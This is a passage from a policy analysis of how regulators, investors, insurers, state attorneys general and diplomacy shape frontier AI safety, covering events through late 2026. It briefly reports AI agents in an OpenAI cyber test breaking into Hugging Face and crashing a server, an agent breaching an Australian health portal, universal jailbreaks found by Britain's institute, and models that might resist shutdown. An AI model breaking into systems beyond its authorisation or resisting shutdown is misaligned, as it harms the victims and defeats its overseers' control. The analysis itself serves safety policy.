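The Code still improves on voluntary promises, because a company can no longer quietly drop its commitments when a competitor catches up. Leicht doubts that Europe has achieved much more than California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers. But SB 53 caps penalties at a million dollars per violation, while the Act would allow a fine of 1.5 billion in the example above. The EU can also demand access to a model and test it.

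European methods may spread even without threats. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* reports that while the Trump administration was drafting its voluntary framework for testing models last summer, people who had helped design the European and British approaches were sharing lessons with it, such as using several independent evaluators. The four layers of the accord that Trump signed in September also resemble the Code's division of responsibility inside a company. This may be coincidence, since banks have long organised risk management in a similar way. But a developer that has already built such a system for the EU has less reason to resist a similar one in the US.

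The planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will be a harder test of Leicht's claim. The Commission could, for example, order both companies to prove, before running another risky cyber test, that their agents cannot break out. That would slow the companies down, and they could hardly limit the change to Europe, because the tests take place in the United States.

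## Can those who provide money, insurance, power and sites set safety conditions?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have committed to spend far more than they earn. They need investors and lenders to cover the difference, and power companies and local authorities to provide electricity and land for data centres. These backers could ask for safer AI in return, but hardly any have. The most detailed safety conditions so far came from two state attorneys general, who could have blocked a change in OpenAI's corporate structure in 2025.

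### What developers need from outsiders

Anthropic took in 4.6 billion dollars in 2025 and more than 33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It has also promised to spend over 800 billion on data centres and computing, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the company's stock-market prospectus. At this year's rate, that is about 18 years of sales. OpenAI told investors in February that it planned to spend about 600 billion on computing by 2030. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits, but the largest cloud companies still issued more than 350 billion dollars of bonds from January to autumn 2026, according to a column in The Brussels Times.

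The chips need enormous amounts of electricity. Amazon is building a 2.2-gigawatt campus for Anthropic, according to Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. Two large nuclear reactors produce about that much power.

Such commitments make developers vulnerable to their backers, but they also make slowing down more expensive. A developer that held back its next model would lose sales and probably still have to pay for most of the computing it had ordered.

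### Investors and lenders

Investors do set conditions, and these have helped change how one frontier developer is governed, but the investors' aim was to increase their returns. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company with no cap on investors' profits, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* explains. OpenAI restructured a year later, and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank then completed a $41 billion investment.

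Gulf state funds have a great deal of money to invest. Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has bought minority stakes in Anthropic and xAI. Neither fund has publicly attached a safety condition to its investments. In a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the prospect of more money in later rounds would give Gulf investors some "soft power" over the company.

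A fund could use that power for safety by making its next investment depend on an independent audit. But Gulf governments also want American chips and data centres on their territory, and would more likely bargain for those. A developer with plenty of willing investors can also turn down one that sets conditions. Anthropic reportedly set out to raise 10 billion dollars early in 2026 and raised 30 billion.

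Some investors also supply computing to the developers they fund. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to 5 billion dollars in Anthropic and Nvidia up to 10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy 30 billion dollars' worth of computing from Microsoft (Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025)). These investors could hurt Anthropic badly by withholding computing, but they earn more when Anthropic uses more of it.

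Lenders have no vote, but they can write binding promises into a loan agreement. Some loans already charge a higher rate if the borrower misses an environmental target, and a bank could do the same if a developer refused outside testing. The penalty would have to be larger than usual, because an extra quarter of a percentage point on 10 billion dollars of debt costs 25 million a year, half the cost of independent testing in the chips section's example.

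The bond market already charges more than that for AI, without changing much. The Brussels Times column puts the interest premium on AI-linked debt at about 1.15 percentage points, against 0.78 for the wider market in safe corporate bonds. If the difference applied to all 350 billion dollars of the cloud companies' new bonds, it would cost them 1.3 billion dollars a year. Lenders also charge for the risk of not being repaid, which differs from the risk to the public. A reckless developer may be more likely to repay its debts than a careful one if it wins the race.

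### Shareholders after the listings

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public on 12 June 2026, and OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing the same month (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. Anthropic's plan spreads power more widely but gives little of it to new shareholders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the plan's five classes of share.

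| Class | Held by | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

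Class A shares carry the other 49.9 per cent of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If every public shareholder voted to demand independent testing and the founders voted against it, the shareholders would lose.

Anthropic's trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace most of the directors, who have that power. This protects Anthropic from investor pressure, whether for faster growth at the expense of safety or for more caution. An outside actor would do better to persuade a few trustees than thousands of shareholders.

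Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law gives shareholders in such companies an unusual right to sue if the directors fail to do so, and in a listed company $2 million worth of shares is enough to qualify. A safety group could afford that, although judges would probably defer to the directors on how to strike the balance.

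Shareholders can achieve little by persuasion when a founder holds a majority of the votes, as at Meta. In 2024 a proposal for a report on misinformation from the company's AI won about 17 per cent of the vote. Its sponsor, the investment firm Arjuna Capital, calculated that this was more than half of the votes not held by insiders. Meta had also resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

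A stock market listing at least forces a company to disclose its risks, because investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. That is more candid than most prospectuses, but disclosing the risks doesn't require the company to change what it does.

### Insurers

Insurers have made a dangerous technology safer before. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when they exploded. An AI insurer could likewise test a developer's safeguards and charge a lower premium if they are good.

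An insurance discount for independent testing would be too small to matter to a large developer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to 300 million dollars of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources gave a much lower figure. If the insurer put the chance of paying out the full 300 million at 4 per cent a year, its expected annual loss would be 12 million. If testing halved that chance, the insurer could cut the annual premium by about 6 million, but the testing might cost 50 million. A start-up that sells AI agents to hospitals would care much more about its premium.

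Many insurers would rather not cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. But businesses that lose cover may ask developers to compensate them for any harm, or choose a model with a better safety record. A few newer firms sell cover specifically for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for example, has its own safety standard for AI agents and audits them against it.

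These policies mostly concern everyday failures, such as a chatbot that gives a customer false information. A catastrophe could cost more than any insurer or the developer itself could pay. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic expects to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it goes public. If it caused $10 trillion of damage, it would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so even a perfectly calculated premium would reflect only a fraction of the danger. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic, and requiring them to carry insurance. Compulsory insurance would give insurers much more power, because a developer that nobody would insure could not operate, but a legislature would first have to make it law.

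### The permission OpenAI needed

OpenAI was founded as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Either attorney general could have gone to court to stop OpenAI from restructuring.

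This gave Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California strong leverage over OpenAI. The company needed to restructure to keep its investors' money, and no one else could consent in their place. Suppose a blocked restructuring would have cost OpenAI 20 billion dollars and the safety conditions would have cost it 1 billion. By the inequality in the opening section, OpenAI should have accepted the conditions if refusing them would have raised the chance of a block by more than five percentage points.

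OpenAI had at first planned to remove the nonprofit's control over the business. After the attorneys general intervened, it agreed to keep that control. The final agreement, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published, also contains these terms:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
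- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings.
- Senior managers will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company will report publicly on its mission every year.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission.

Besides safety commitments, Bonta obtained a promise that OpenAI's headquarters would stay in California. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, counted 20 concessions in the two states' agreements. It considered the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose (Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025)).

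The committee has delayed some models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had caused other delays. This is one of the few known cases in which a safety body has slowed a frontier developer's releases. But the attorneys general may deserve only part of the credit, because the committee has had its authority since September 2024, a year before the agreement, and Kolter's quoted remarks do not include dates for the delays. The agreement mainly made it harder for OpenAI to take that authority away.

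The conditions did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber test, but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed testing three days later, and the attack followed within a week. The coalition could not establish whether the committee knew about any of this. The committee can oversee development as well as releases. However, its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff.

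Critics also doubt that the nonprofit is independent. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, which satisfied a condition that a second director serve only on that board. But nine of its 11 directors still sit on the company's board too, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The nonprofit also held about 26 per cent of the company after the deal, a stake worth 130 billion dollars (CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)). If a slowdown cut the share price by a tenth, the nonprofit would lose 13 billion dollars.

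The attorneys general lost their best threat once OpenAI had restructured, but they can still go to court. Around the end of September, California served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has served one too. On 15 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

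Officials in other states asked for more, though they had less leverage. Fifteen attorneys general, most from Republican states, demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that such tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI did not need their consent for anything, so they could threaten it only with lawsuits. Most officials who deal with other developers are in the same position, because Anthropic, Google and Meta did not start as charities and are unlikely to need a similar permission.

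### Power and sites

The Brussels Times column cites a poll in which about two thirds of Americans oppose the construction of data centres, and says that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth 130 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026. A delay is much less serious than a refusal, and earlier figures suggest that delays are more common. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted 64 billion dollars' worth of affected projects between May 2024 and March 2025, of which 46 billion were delayed and 18 billion blocked. Developers may also move a blocked project to a nearby county.

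If local opposition cut the growth of computing power from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold gain in effective compute would take 14 months instead of 12, according to the model in the section on chips. That would be a short delay for so much political effort.

It would not make the models safer either. Residents worry about noise, water and electricity bills, and a company can address these without changing how it trains its models. A developer that runs short of computing power might cut its safety research first, since customers do not pay for it.

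Planning boards generally have authority only over land use, so a county would probably struggle to demand safety tests in return for a building permit. American power companies usually have to serve customers on equal terms, so they cannot easily refuse a developer for being careless about safety. State legislatures have more freedom. A 2025 Texas law allows the grid operator to cut off very large new users in a power emergency, and a state could similarly require an independent safety audit before a data centre that trains frontier models can connect to the grid. A general halt, such as the Texas approval pause of August 2026, delays careful and careless developers alike.

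### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The customer that pressed an AI developer hardest in 2026, the Pentagon, wanted fewer safety limits. When Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on surveillance and weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of work with other defence contractors. This threatened Anthropic far more than cancelling its small Pentagon contract would have, because many of its customers also sell to the Pentagon.

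OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic kept its limits and sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's views. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Anthropic also gained from the dispute, as its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart.

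A government that wanted safer AI could copy Hegseth's method and bar its contractors from using models that no independent party has tested. But Anthropic's refusal suggests that even a very powerful customer may fail if it asks a developer to give up something its founders believe in. The dispute also gives developers reason to be wary of accepting foreign safety demands, because their own government may punish them for doing so.

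### Offers of a new home

The dispute led some Europeans to suggest that Anthropic should move to Europe. Leicht thinks this is impossible for now. Anthropic has around a million chips coming into service in a single American project, while Europe's public AI supercomputers have about 57,000 in total. If the company left, Washington could use export controls to cut it off from its American data centres. Anthropic would also have to restart preparations for a stock-market listing, in a smaller capital market. Because everyone knows that Anthropic cannot leave, a European offer gives it no bargaining power, and a public offer would force it to declare its loyalty to the United States.

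Leicht would prefer allied countries to attract part of the developers' business by offering government contracts, pension fund investment, quick permits and lower taxes. A country that hosted a developer's data centres could then threaten to switch them off if the developer broke a contract. He argues that if allies together could shut down a tenth of the world's capacity for running AI models, they would have some leverage over everyone.

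Host countries might gain bargaining power over time, whereas Delaware and California lost theirs once they had consented. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in 1971 that a mining company can bargain hard before it digs a mine but cannot move the mine afterwards, so the host government can then raise its demands. He called this the obsolescing bargain. It applies only partly to AI, because chips make up most of a data centre's cost and a developer can ship them elsewhere. A developer that expected the host to raise its demands would also insist on guarantees before building.

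Leicht wants allies to have reliable access to AI, but the offer he proposes could work against safety. It includes looser copyright rules, and the additional data centres would speed up development. If several countries competed for the same developer, the one that asked for the strictest tests would probably lose it. The countries could avoid this by agreeing to offer cheap power and fast permits only to developers that accept independent testing. Britain reportedly courted Anthropic in the spring of 2026 with proposals for a larger London office and a second stock-market listing, but no safety condition has become public.

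## What has diplomacy obtained from Washington and Beijing?

Since 2023, diplomacy has helped persuade most leading American developers to publish safety policies, and helped persuade some to let British officials test unreleased models. The United States and China have also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, though outsiders probably had little influence on that agreement. None of these agreements limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

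A government with no chip factory and no large market can still invite a president to a summit, which means his staff have to work out what he will say about AI. It can pay scientists to write a report that rivals accept as a fair account of the danger. It can carry messages between rivals, or offer a leader the prestige of hosting or founding something. It can also get a written promise, with a date, so that journalists, legislators and courts can later hold whoever made it to account.

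Talk works best when both sides would gain from cooperating and hold back only because each doubts the other. Suppose that warning a rival about a runaway AI agent is worth 10 to each government if both do it, and nothing to a government that does it alone. Staying silent is worth 6 whatever the rival does. A government should then give warnings if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same, and a few good meetings might persuade it of that. But if staying silent while the rival gives warnings is worth 12, silence is the better choice whatever the rival does, so reassurance would not change the decision. A slowdown may be closer to this second case, because a country that kept going while its rival slowed could take the lead.

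### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China over the objections of some in his own party. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments at the summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Washington backed the first full edition in January 2025 but not the second, in February 2026.

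At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made promises. After that the summits moved away from safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a general statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice-President JD Vance told the meeting that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the companies' new promises concerned data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

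India wanted this change of subject. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that India had used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift discussion of AI from security and precaution to development and inclusion. Many poorer countries care more about getting AI than about slowing it. The summits therefore gained signatories partly because signing committed countries to less, and a host that wants a demanding text may have to accept fewer signatories.

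### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level.

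The research organisation METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there cannot have caused them. But Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and several others published theirs within days or weeks of the Paris deadline, which strongly suggests that the deadline mattered. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework in August 2025, about three months after a date it had set itself. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, was on METR's list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not signed the commitments.

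Some developers have since weakened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it had adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay only under narrower conditions, including having a lead over its competitors. That condition is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are close behind.

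Other changes have strengthened safety frameworks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist being shut down. Lawmakers have also turned part of the Seoul promise into a duty. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and signatories of the EU's Code must have one too. Legislators could demand this more easily because most of the companies had already promised it.

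Breaking a commitment can at least embarrass a company. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its first safety document on the model only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation and faced no penalty beyond the embarrassment.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

At Bletchley Park, several leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do the testing and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to early access. But by the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

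The institute said in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models and had found "universal jailbreaks", methods that get round a model's safeguards for almost any harmful request, in every system it examined. These jailbreaks had become harder to find, though. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Developers have fixed many of the weaknesses that the institute reported to them.

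This is the clearest success of diplomacy without threats. Britain proposed the arrangement, and the companies would probably not have offered a foreign government their unreleased models otherwise. In return, they get expert testing that they could not easily buy, because the institute has about 66 million pounds a year, experienced researchers and access to the government's secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

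But no law obliges a developer to take part. Google confirmed to TIME that it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public. The institute cannot block a release, and a developer that dislikes its findings can give it less time or access for the next model. The EU, by contrast, has a legal right to access but may have too few staff to use it fully.

Washington could end the British access too. Another order like the June directive would shut out most of the institute's staff because they are not American. Britain therefore has to stay useful to both the US government and the companies, which gives it a reason not to use its findings to press either hard.

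### The United Nations

| UN forum | What it produces | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Yearly reports on AI's risks and benefits | Nobody |
| Global dialogue | Debate, and a summary by its co-chairs | Nobody |
| General Assembly | Resolutions | No state or developer, though it can create UN bodies and fund them |
| Security Council | Briefings and, if it agrees, resolutions | Every member state, unless a permanent member vetoes |

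The Security Council is the only UN body that could order the United States and China to slow down, and as permanent members both can veto its resolutions.

The scientific panel grew out of a 39-member advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres created in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in 2025 and excluded military uses of AI from both. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can respond to events quickly, and it called for stronger protections after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). Its reports could give governments a common set of facts, but they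 are less likely to influence an American administration that voted against the panel's membership.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted to limit cooperation to sharing best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

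The briefing put requests from the developers on record before both host governments. A middle power that proposes incident reporting can now point out that the head of Anthropic has asked for it. But the Council adopted no rule, and it had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024.

Campaigners have asked for more than the UN has offered. In September 2025, during the General Assembly, over 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and suggested controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without human oversight as examples. In Schelling's terms, such prohibitions are deterrence, so they should be easier to obtain than a slowdown. The deadline is weeks away, and no treaty is close.

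### China's own organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules for AI outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

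Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Malaysia and Kenya among WAICO's members. The United States, Japan, India and the EU countries are absent, and China is the only member with a frontier developer. WAICO's declared aim is safe, fair and beneficial AI. Xi also promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, which probably matter more to many members than safety rules.

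WAICO cannot slow American developers, but it may give its members a little influence over Chinese ones. Beijing wants to be seen as the leader of countries that the American-led groups leave out, so it needs them to join. Brazil or Kenya could agree to take part only if Chinese developers publish safety frameworks like those promised in Seoul. Beijing would lose little by agreeing, and refusing would be awkward for a government that presents AI safety as a common cause. So far, however, China seems to have influenced the other members more than they have influenced it.

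### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their governments have written down only part of what officials say they agreed on AI.

| Point | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written texts from both governments |
| A channel for warnings about AI incidents | Written texts from both governments |
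| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | A speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as an expectation |
| AI should stay under human control | Xi's remarks, as Chinese state media report them |
| Humans take part in military decisions | Spoken accounts by Bessent |

The White House and the Chinese State Council each issued a text at the end of the Washington summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely apart from the name of the talks and the timing of the next exchange. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue" and promised it "in" November. On 10 or 11 November, Bessent said that the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced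 models, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

The military understanding is much less solid. Bessent announced it on television on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, but VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi speaks of guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping it under human control but does not mention the military. Presidents Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima in November 2024, when both governments' written accounts said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

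Bessent also described the understanding in several ways during the same interview. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would prevent an armed drone from choosing its own target, while the last would allow it if a general had ordered the attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

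The narrower reading seems more likely, because both armed forces want more automation. In September US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who has four seconds to approve a strike is "involved" in the decision but has little control over it.

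Trump and Xi are due to meet again at December's G20 summit in Miami. Other G20 governments could ask them to put the military understanding into the summit's final text. Washington and Beijing would give up very little by agreeing if they meant what Bessent said, so a refusal would be some evidence that they did not.

### Making the incident channel work

The channel could help prevent a crisis. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and shut down an American hospital, Washington might mistake it for an attack. But neither government has said which incidents would require a warning or what the warning would contain (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

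In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first need to make its own developers report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff. He thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm. If the victim had been Chinese, the Hugging Face break-in might have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

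A warning is also useful only if the receiver believes it. Suppose Washington thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If Beijing would send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of attacks, a warning raises the chance of an accident from 50 to 80 per cent. If Beijing would claim an accident equally often in both cases, Washington would learn nothing from the warning. To be believed, Beijing would have to attach evidence that is hard to fake, such as records of what the agent did, and these could reveal how a secret system works. Triolo therefore expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

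Governments can also leave a hotline unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. AI incidents may be easier to discuss because both sides could suffer them by accident. But a government may find silence more useful when tensions are high, so it would help if technicians on both sides exchanged routine reports and knew each other before anything serious happened.

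Outsiders could contribute here without confronting either power. The EU already receives incident reports from developers under the AI Act, and other countries see attacks on their own systems. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If these governments used a common form for reporting incidents, Washington and Beijing could adopt it instead of inventing their own.

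### Who caused the talks?

The timing suggests that the two governments wanted the talks anyway. Fudan University (2026) wrote after the May summit in Beijing that the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. That was two months before the attack on Hugging Face and four before the American executives called for a slower pace. Berkowitz reports that Bessent worked on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit, so the channel cannot have originated in the Security Council briefing a few days later.

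The incidents and the executives' warnings probably still made the talks more urgent. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) credits the executives with helping to create the conditions for the September summit. Earlier diplomacy may have helped too, since Beijing had accepted at Bletchley Park that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and American and Chinese scientists had discussed the danger unofficially for years.

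The talks have been limited to what suits both sides. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to discuss slowing down. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because Chinese models were dangerous. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding.

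Optimists reply that small agreements often precede larger ones. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1963 to set up a hotline, which limited no weapons, but they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months and a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. The hotline did not cause those treaties, which followed a crisis over Cuba that had frightened both governments. AI diplomacy may still lack a similar scare.

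### Could a middle power broker and certify?

Tran makes the most developed case that middle powers could do more than host meetings. Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does, so regulators have to rely on audits, certificates and records of how the developer works, much as medicines regulators approve some drugs on trial evidence without knowing exactly how they work. This gives authority to whoever runs the audits. Tran argues that if Washington and Beijing cannot check each other's claims, a technically capable country that both trust could check them.

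Algeria set a good precedent in another field in January 1981, when it brokered the release of 52 Americans held hostage in Iran. The United States moved nearly 8 billion dollars of frozen Iranian assets into a Bank of England account in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money could be released once Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. The United States and Iran did not trust each other to keep the bargain, but both trusted Algeria.

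Algeria, however, could see the hostages leave, while a country that certified a slowdown would need to know what was happening inside hundreds of data centres. Washington and Tehran had also broken off diplomatic relations, so they needed someone to carry their messages. Trump and Xi talk to each other directly. They need a third party more to verify compliance than to carry messages, and verification requires far more access.

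None of the countries in Tran's cases has yet certified an American promise for China or a Chinese one for the United States, though they gained influence for themselves. South Korea won a favour for its own companies by persuading Washington to let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their factories in China. Singapore wrote a voluntary framework for AI governance that companies have used as a template, and India changed the language of international meetings. Tran does not claim to have proved that a country's position between the powers gives it leverage.

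Countries are also finding it harder to stay neutral. South Korea and Singapore have joined Pax Silica, and Beijing may doubt that they could judge an American developer fairly. Britain has the best testers, but they work closely with British intelligence, which rules them out as inspectors in China. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the international network of AI safety institutes that Washington helped found, but it would need a lot of technical help.

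Singapore could start smaller, by having its experts run the same safety tests on a Chinese and an American model and publish the results side by side. The leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so the experts can test those without Beijing's cooperation. An American developer would have to give them similar access to one of its models. The results would reveal nothing about the models that either country keeps secret, but they would give Washington and Beijing findings that neither had produced, and a chance to find out whether they trust the testers.

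## Do personal connections and insiders change decisions?

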